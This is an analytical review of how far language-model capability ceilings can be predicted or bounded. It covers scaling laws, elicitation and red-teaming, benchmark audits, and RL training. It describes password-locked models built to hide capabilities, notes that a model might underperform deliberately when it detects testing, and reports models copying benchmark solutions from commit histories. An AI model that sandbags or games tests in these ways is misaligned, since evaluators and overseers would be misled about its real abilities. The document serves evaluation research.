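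"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" predicts how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, using only scores on simpler tests. It also finds that several abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models follow smooth S-curves, which can be predicted from smaller models. The method works well for ranking models and for forecasting the steep part of a curve. The top is harder to forecast, because models may not have come near it yet on the hardest tasks.

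Multiple-choice tests pose a different difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces it across five model families and twelve such benchmarks. The loss on the correct answer falls fairly regularly as compute increases. To calculate accuracy, testers convert that loss into a probability, compare it with the probabilities of the wrong options, and record only which option is most probable. These steps weaken the relationship with compute.

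Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. The model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 10% and the same wrong option 12%. Its loss on the correct answer is much lower, 2.3 instead of 3.9, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, researchers would also have to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which a scaling law for the loss does not do.

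Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how task performance changes as models improve, and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time. In other cases the results got worse with scale, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to convert an asymptote in loss into a maximum score, since the conversion has to hold well beyond the data.

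Supporters of curve-fitting can reply that many of these failures come from predicting the wrong quantity. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The developers first predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute, then used an S-curve to convert this loss into accuracy. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold range of compute and only slightly underestimated the accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves think scaling laws for the wrong answers may be possible.

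The reply is convincing for tasks where performance changes predictably with scale, but developers chose the tasks in these examples and reported the results themselves. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes an exception, a test on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The 39% may be too pessimistic for a team that picks its measure carefully and controls its own training runs. Even so, each successful forecast was for a particular larger model. None tested an asymptote, which would require a model so large that further growth made no difference.

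### One recipe, one data mix, one metric

Even when a curve fits well and has the right shape, its asymptote applies only while the developer keeps the same recipe and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much both had improved. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 arithmetic operations per model. At the largest budget, the newer data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. A curve fitted with 2019 data would have been badly out of date by 2025, even if the developer had kept the same recipe.

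These figures compare models at one small budget, so they show that the curve moved but not whether its asymptote did. Loss could not have shown this either, because the training data differed and Patel and Han did not consider the models' losses on a fixed text comparable. They instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made their results noisier.

The choice of metric matters most for peak capability. A floor under the loss does not limit what a model can do, because a model can become much more capable while its loss stays the same. In the clearest example, from OpenAI, letting a model reason in writing before it answers greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pre-training.

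A capable model can also have a high loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. They expect auditors to spot a trick this crude, but think subtler versions are likely. They support limits on perplexity as one measure among several. They worry more that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, with no further fall in the loss.

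## The case for treating every score as a lower bound

If later work can add so much to a finished model, its test scores may be well below what it can do. Many people who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities take this view of every score. They argue that a success proves the capability exists, while a failure proves only that one attempt under one set of conditions did not work. The same objection applies to fitted curves, because every point comes from somebody's attempt. If testers measured the full capability of the small models in a family but not of the largest, the curve would flatten even though capability had kept rising.

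### What a run of failures rules out

More testing only slowly lowers the 3% success rate that a hundred failures leave open. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still possible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper bound is close to 3/n, so testers need 1,000 failures to bring it down to 0.3% and 10,000 to reach 0.03%. An attacker may need only one success. To say that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, testers would have to show that the model succeeds no more than about once in 9,500 attempts, which takes about 28,000 failures in a row.

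All those attempts have to use the same prompt, harness and budget. If testers divide 100 attempts equally among ten prompts and all of them fail, ten failures per prompt are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26% for any one of them. An attacker would keep using whichever prompt worked.

The attempts may also share a fault. If the harness cuts off every answer after 500 words and the task needs 800, the model will fail however often the testers try, and the formula will give a tiny success rate for a task the model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately if it detected that it was being tested.

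### How the UK AI Security Institute searches

Testers at the AI Security Institute try to find such faults with a checklist of good practice for elicitation. They first need a baseline score, taken before any special effort, to tell whether a technique has helped. They choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They also check for leakage of material from the final test into the data they use to develop their methods. Careless elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is, for example when testers tune a prompt on the test questions.

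The testers then look for glaring failures, such as a model that keeps answering in a format the marking program cannot read. They make sure the model uses its tools properly, and they try the prompting techniques that might help, including asking it to reason in steps. They may have the model write several answers and pick the best, or build a harness that has it revise its work repeatedly. They record which techniques worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

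How far the search should go depends on which attackers the testers have in mind. The institute distinguishes between possible attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A student with a chat window would get different results from the same model than a well-funded laboratory would, and testers can estimate the results for each separately.

Even a completed checklist covers only the techniques that testers already know. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Testers also have little time, because developers often replace a model within months.

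### How large the gains are

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a vocabulary test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues therefore converted the gains from post-training techniques into training compute (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model took compute C to train, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to match its improved score without the technique, the gain is C′/C.

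Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tests above 20. Other techniques brought gains of a similar size, though some greatly increased the cost of using the model:

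| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | 1 |
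| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| An agent that plans and revises (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Many of these estimates are minimums, because the researchers often knew only that the improved model had beaten a particular larger one.

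These figures are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, so they have little confidence in any single figure and more in the general picture. They could not say how much the techniques would add together, or how the gains would change with model size. Some of the gains are also no longer available to testers. Developers now train many models to reason step by step, so asking them to would probably add much less than it did in 2023.

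A more recent measurement shows how much a model's score can depend on the length of the search for a good prompt. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the changes that help. They ran every search with the same model, Qwen3-8B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. With a budget of 600 calls to the model, GEPA found no prompt better than the original, which scored about 40%. It reached 53% with 2,400 calls and 57% with 16,700.

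A different search method, which the researchers had designed, reached 64% with the same number of calls, even though a tester who saw the gains shrinking might have put the ceiling just under 60%. The method also beat GEPA on three of the five other benchmarks, with no reliable difference on the remaining two.

Chance affected the score even more than the choice of method did. Three runs of GEPA, with 16,700 calls each, scored 57%, 41% and 40% on HotpotQA. A team with the budget for only one run might have concluded that better prompts made almost no difference.

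### Capabilities hidden on purpose

In an ordinary test, nobody knows the model's true maximum, so nobody can say what share of it a search has found. Researchers can create a known maximum by hiding a capability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password was the known maximum, and the researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

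On one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. In a test of translating French words, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because the dictionary supplies the ability the test is supposed to measure.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, though the multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

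The results were much worse with poor demonstrations. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models' scores rose above Llama's but often stayed far below the known maximum, even with extra demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude when it tested for dangerous capabilities. If the newer model could do much better than the older one, that test might have missed the difference.

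Fine-tuning a model on correct demonstrations can still leave it short of its peak capability. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on good reference answers left a large gap. The model had originally learned the task through reinforcement learning and had probably developed a way of answering that differed from the reference answers. Demonstrations from the original strong model closed the gap almost completely, but testers looking for an unknown capability would not have them.

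The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to mark answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. A model that solves one problem in a million would produce a correct answer in only about one of every 1,560 rounds of 640 attempts.

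Fine-tuning is least reliable as a test of capabilities that the testers themselves lack, because they cannot demonstrate the task and often cannot recognise a good answer. If people can do a task well, a model's failure after careful fine-tuning is much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

How far these results apply to other models depends partly on the strength of the lock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that if anyone can easily recover a hidden capability, success reflects the weakness of the lock more than the quality of the method. The paper aims to create harder test cases, using one training stage to increase resistance to prompting and another to increase resistance to fine-tuning. The capability must also still be in the model, or testers would be looking for something that the training had erased.

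*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a second model with a stronger lock, trained further so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. One simple way to recover the hidden capability is to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. This requires no demonstrations or training, but it recovers only part of the capability. A tester without the password for comparison would see an improved score and no sign that more capability remained.

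Greenblatt and colleagues also hid a capability from the start of training, in a very small model that learned to apply simple functions in sequence. Recovering it took two to four times as much data but still succeeded. They caution that real hidden capabilities may be harder to recover, because their larger models had been specially trained on the tasks that the password later locked.

### When elicitation does set an upper bound

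Testers who are better at elicitation than any likely attacker could still set a usable upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out the conditions for doing this with a "red team" of testers who stand in for the people who might misuse a model. The team must be at least as able as those people, and the model and its surroundings must stay the same.

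Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors search hard and fail, that is good evidence that a lone terrorist would fail too, but much weaker evidence about a government with thousands of engineers or a specialist in an area of biology that none of the contractors has studied.

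An able red team can also miss a capability because it tries far fewer prompts than users will. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 brings out a dangerous capability. A red team that tries 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one that works, whereas a million users who try one prompt each will find about ten. If the users share their discoveries, the team has to match all of them together. Redwood accepts that no red team is more competent than the whole open-source community, but argues that a team can keep up with a lone attacker because both can read the methods the community publishes.

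Human skill may also be the wrong standard for some tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts. An agent that copied the humans might do worse than one that used a strategy suited to its own strengths. The red team therefore has to find strategies that no person would use, which human demonstrations won't supply.

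Redwood's second condition, that nothing changes after the test, is hardest to meet when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or use methods that did not exist when the red team tested it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people could afford it, and no red team can test everything they might try.

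A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and it can forecast the improvements and leave a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest starting protective measures at capability levels below those that currently seem dangerous. Retesting and safety margins both depend on the company keeping the weights secure. If someone steals them, the company can no longer control how people use the model or withdraw it when a new test gives a worrying result.

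Even if both conditions hold, the red team usually measures performance on a safer substitute for the real harm. Testers might ask a model to plant flaws in practice software and then estimate how many it could plant in a company's real code. A thorough search puts an upper bound on performance on the practice task, but that bound applies to the real code only if the estimate is sound.

### Estimating how much of the search is left

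Testers who cannot match every future user might instead estimate how much a longer search would find. Spangher and colleagues tried this for prompts in a study of how well language models can convey concepts to one another. They broke prompts into short fragments, such as "no filler words", and collected more by asking a model for suggestions and extracting them from prompts that GEPA had written. A search program then looked for the highest-scoring combination.

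To estimate how many fragments they had not found, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If almost every animal in today's catch has turned up before, few remain uncaught. If S is the number of different fragments found so far, f1 the number that turned up exactly once and f2 the number that turned up exactly twice, the estimated total is

N = S + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

With 60 different fragments, of which 30 turned up once and 10 turned up twice, the estimated total N is about 100, so about 40 have not been found. The researchers fitted a curve to the score as the search added fragments to the prompt. They extended the curve to the estimated total and took its asymptote as the maximum score with an unlimited number of fragments.

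They then tested the projected maximum by fitting the curve to the early part of the search on each of six benchmarks and counting how often a later prompt exceeded it. At 95% confidence, this should happen no more than 5% of the time, but it happened 27% of the time. The rate ranged from 16% on HotpotQA to 56% on HoVer, a fact-checking test.

The curves predicted scores well, with a typical error of about two percentage points. But an unbiased forecast is too low about half the time, and an upper bound must almost never be too low. The researchers improved the bound by requiring that the curve not slope downwards, that its asymptote be at least as high as the best score so far, and that each fit use at least eight points. For forecasts up to eight fragments ahead, later prompts then scored above the bound only 2.4% of the time.

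On five of the six benchmarks, the new ceiling was the best score the search had already reached. This is a fair sign that this search had stopped improving, but another search might still do better. For one benchmark, the estimated total number of fragments was 337 when Qwen3-8B proposed them and 1,061 when a more advanced model did. On four of the five benchmarks checked, fragments that turned up only once were worth more than those that turned up three times or more, so the fragments not yet found may be among the best. The method also leaves out changes that do not divide into fragments, such as a different tone.

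Spangher and colleagues do not claim a limit for all possible prompts. On a benchmark with fixed answers, that limit is 100%, since a prompt could list the answers. Any useful ceiling therefore needs a rule about which prompts count as reasonable, as in the French dictionary example.

Prompts are only part of the search, because a model may also behave differently in different settings. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a theoretical paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, worked out how many queries it takes to measure a model in m environments. These might be hospitals with different patients or computer networks with different software. If the environments have nothing in common, testers need on the order of

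m / ε²

queries to get every success rate right to within ε. For 50 environments and a margin of five percentage points, that is 50 × 400, or 20,000 queries, up to a constant factor. Testers who want to know only the highest success rate save almost nothing, because they cannot tell which environment has it without measuring them all.

Overlap between the environments makes the task much easier. Testers can draw questions from a shared pool and give each result more weight for the environments where that question is common. The number of queries then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of environments. Going from 50 environments to 1,000 takes 20 times as many queries if the environments are unrelated, but only about 1.4 times as many if the overlap stays equally strong and the testers want 95% confidence throughout. But testers have to know what the environments are, and nobody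 can list the ones future users will create.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing can fail completely when the claim is about every possible input. A model might refuse a dangerous request on all but 2,001 of about 1.1 trillion possible inputs (the number of different strings of 40 binary digits), with the exceptions in a single block at a random place. After 137 million queries, testers would have at least a 75% chance of having missed the block, in which case they would have seen the same answers as from a model with no exceptions.

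Some systems are easier to check. If testers know that a rule has a particular mathematical form, a wrong version may fail on half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. Nobody knows of a comparable guarantee for large language models.

The theorem also assumes that testers can only send inputs and read answers. Testers who fine-tune the model don't have that limit. In the password experiments, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of a hidden capability, even though testers could hardly have guessed the password.

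## The case that most observed ceilings belong to the test

Better elicitation does not help with a question whose official answer is wrong. Some researchers suspect that such faults, along with tests that are too easy, explain most plateaus in published scores. They think a team that sees scores level off should check the test before drawing conclusions about the models. Audits in 2026 strongly supported their view, finding faults in roughly a sixth to two fifths of the items in three well-known hard benchmarks. The claim about most plateaus is harder to establish because nobody has audited most benchmarks this closely.

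### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they took the scores of the top five models and divided the gap between the highest and lowest by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If R is the result, their saturation index is

S = e^(−R²)

An index close to 1 means chance could easily have produced the gap. On MATH-500, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2% and the estimated uncertainty was 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points with an uncertainty of 9.3 points, and the index was 0.22.

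Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. A high index shows that a test no longer separates the best models, but not why. LiveBench's makers update its questions regularly to keep them out of training data, yet the top five models were within 1.1 points of one another at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation among the models. Faulty questions that every good model gets wrong could produce the same pattern.

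The researchers also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to find out what delays saturation. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller tests more saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, nor did avoiding templated questions. Multilingual tests seemed to saturate more slowly, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

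Keeping the questions secret also made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A real benefit could easily go unnoticed in so small a group.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, and these were more saturated than the rest. They were also older, averaging 51 months compared with 31 for the others. The faults may have caused the saturation, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

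### What a faulty item does to a score

Let f be the share of items with a wrong official answer, a the system's accuracy on the sound items, and g the share of faulty items on which it happens to give the official wrong answer. Then

score = a(1 − f) + gf

If 4% of the answer key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly (a = 100%, g = 0) scores 96%. To score 98%, a system would have to match the key on at least half of the faulty items. It might do so by memorising the wrong answers from a leaked copy, making the same mistake as the question's author, or guessing luckily.

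Wrong answers in the key also hide differences between good models. Suppose one model gets 99% of the correctly keyed items right and another gets 97%, so the second makes three times as many mistakes. If 4% of the items are keyed wrongly and neither model ever matches a wrong key, they score 95.0% and 93.1%, and the second appears to make only 1.4 times as many mistakes.

### What the audits found

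SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the slowdown came from the models or the problems.

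The auditors had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

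The 59.4% applies only to problems that a good model had trouble with, and the figure for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The auditors found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the test's ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, which fits the slowdown well. This ceiling is approximate because a model might guess the required function name, and the auditors described some of the flawed problems as extremely difficult, not impossible.

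OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

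Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and its hardest section, Tier 4, is research-level. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

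In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to get right as originally marked, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 would have been 62%. Models stuck at 60% would then have seemed to have reached their limit in research mathematics, when they had solved almost every problem that could earn a mark. Hard tests may be especially prone to such errors, because few people can check the answers.

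### How long hard benchmarks have lasted

Even a carefully made test may be useful for only a year or so. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified in September 2025, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the 97.6% score and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

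| Benchmark | Launch | High score | Time from launch | What happened to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 80.9%, February 2026 | 18 months | Auditors found at least 82 of 500 flawed; OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6%, end of 2025 | About 9 months; not yet near the top | No reported change |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7 in June 2026, leaving 43 |
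| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 80.3% | About 8 months | OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken |

The new version of Tier 4 explains only part of the rise. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro held the record on the original set in January 2026, with 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%. If it had also solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch later corrected, and the old key had marked those answers wrong, it would have had at most 27 of the 41 private problems in the new set, or 66%. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41. The test conditions also differed, since Epoch had to run GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website, but most of the improvement from 66% to 98% is probably real.

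OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which might raise doubts about its own models' scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, which OpenAI's access can't explain.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, is the best counterexample to the claim that low scores come from bad tests. Its makers gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle was solved by at least two people with no special training. Impossible puzzles therefore cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model in ARC Prize's results for 2025, scored 37.6%. The score was limited by the model, or by the harness and budget the testers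 gave it. The figure predates most of the gains on Tier 4 and is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### When a score exceeds the capability

A fault in a test can also make a model look better than it is. The most familiar cause is contamination, in which test material gets into the training data. SWE-bench Verified is particularly exposed because its problems and solutions are public.

OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to vary its approach. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only that problem's identifier.

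GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests depended on a setting that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. If those 31 are among the 82 flawed problems, a model that solved them from memory, along with every fair problem, would score almost 90% on a test whose fair ceiling is 83.6%. The experiment shows that models remember some of the problems, but not how many points of any score come from memory.

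Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to resist contamination, and OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. New or secret problems would not have prevented this, because the models found the answers during the test.

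Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's engineers found tasks in SWE-bench Pro where the hidden tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass. Together, tests that are too lenient and tests that are too strict narrow the range of possible scores. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, ten have tests that reject every correct repair and another ten have tests that accept any plausible attempt. A model that can solve none of the tasks scores 10%, and one that can solve all of them scores 90%. A model that can solve half gets the correct score of 50% only because the two kinds of fault cancel out.

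The top score on SWE-bench Pro suggests that both kinds of fault matter. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% whose main problem was lenient tests. The other 24.7% have faults that mostly work against a correct solution, so if nobody could pass those tasks fairly, the ceiling would be about 75%. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model guessed what the strict tests required, remembered it or copied it, or whether the reviewers were too quick to call a task broken.

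### Telling the test's ceiling from the model's

Suppose the best models from several companies all score about 85% on a 400-question test and all fail the same 50 questions. Experts should check those 50 first, since an error in the answer key would make every model fail the same question. They should answer the questions without seeing the key, then compare their answers with it. If they find 30 of the 50 faulty, faulty questions account for up to 7.5 of the missing 15 points.

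The 85% could still be too high after that audit, which covers only questions that every model failed. The audit misses questions that models pass by copying or because the marking is lenient. It also misses faulty questions that one model passes because it has memorised the answer. Auditors can reduce both problems by including a random sample of the questions that models got right. Even when every model fails a sound question, that does not prove a limit of the models, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or too small a budget.

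The next step is to rerun the same models on the corrected questions with the same harness and budget. If the score rises from 85% to 92%, errors in the test accounted for those seven points. If it hardly moves, the limit more likely comes from the models or the way the testers ran them. Testers should report scores separately for corrected and unchanged questions, and list any they removed, because removing hard questions raises scores even if the answer key was right. A smaller test is also less precise. Each of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4 is worth 2.4 points.

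Comparing the models with experts can show how much of the remaining gap anyone could close. If qualified people disagree because the question lacks enough information, the task itself limits the score, as with Bayes error. If they agree with one another and with the key but the models answer differently, the models are probably wrong.

Experts can agree that a problem is sound and still be wrong. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet the later audit found at least 82 flawed problems among the 500 selected. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the AI agents did, and the two groups sometimes disagreed about what was wrong. Research mathematics is even harder to grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a group of mathematicians who spent two days at Harvard grading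 proofs written by AI. They accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so close to that threshold that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

Finally, testers can give the models harder questions of the same kind. If models that tied on the old test now score differently, the old test failed to show the difference. METR's suite of timed tasks needs longer tasks for the same reason. After Tier 4, Epoch turned to problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from a list of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of 72 hours and $300. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved almost all of Tier 4, solved two of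 the 68 problems (3%).

Lean removes most of the doubt about marking, but somebody still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that 50 of the 68 translations came from an existing Google project and that AI produced the other 18, which may contain errors. A mistake could turn an open conjecture into an easy exercise, and the model would get credit for a result it had not proved.

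An unsolved problem also comes with no evidence that anyone can solve it, so a low score might reflect the limits of mathematics as a whole. But according to Epoch AI, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. All the solutions appeared after the training data of the tested models ended, so the models could not have memorised them. At least a quarter of the problems were therefore solvable, which puts the test's ceiling above Astra's score of 3%. Astra's own ceiling may also be higher, since a larger budget or more attempts might have produced more proofs.

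## Does further training raise the ceiling or bring out what was already there?

Further training might also get more proofs out of a model like Astra. If training after pre-training only brings out what the base model could already do occasionally, testers could estimate the ceiling of everything built on that model by giving it thousands of attempts at each problem and counting the problems it ever solves. That would be a serious answer to people who regard every score as a lower bound. If later training adds abilities, the count is just another lower bound, and the model may exceed it after the next round of training.

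The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. The S-shaped curves fitted to this kind of training can't settle the dispute.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested on six benchmarks, allowing between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. For programming and for questions about images, they started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

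With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. Their lead shrank as the number of attempts increased, and the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook the trained models in programming and visual reasoning.

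The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
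| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve a new problem on one attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems. The pattern has exceptions. On MATH-500, after 150 steps, the same model scored a point higher than the base model at 256 attempts, but by step 450 it scored lower.

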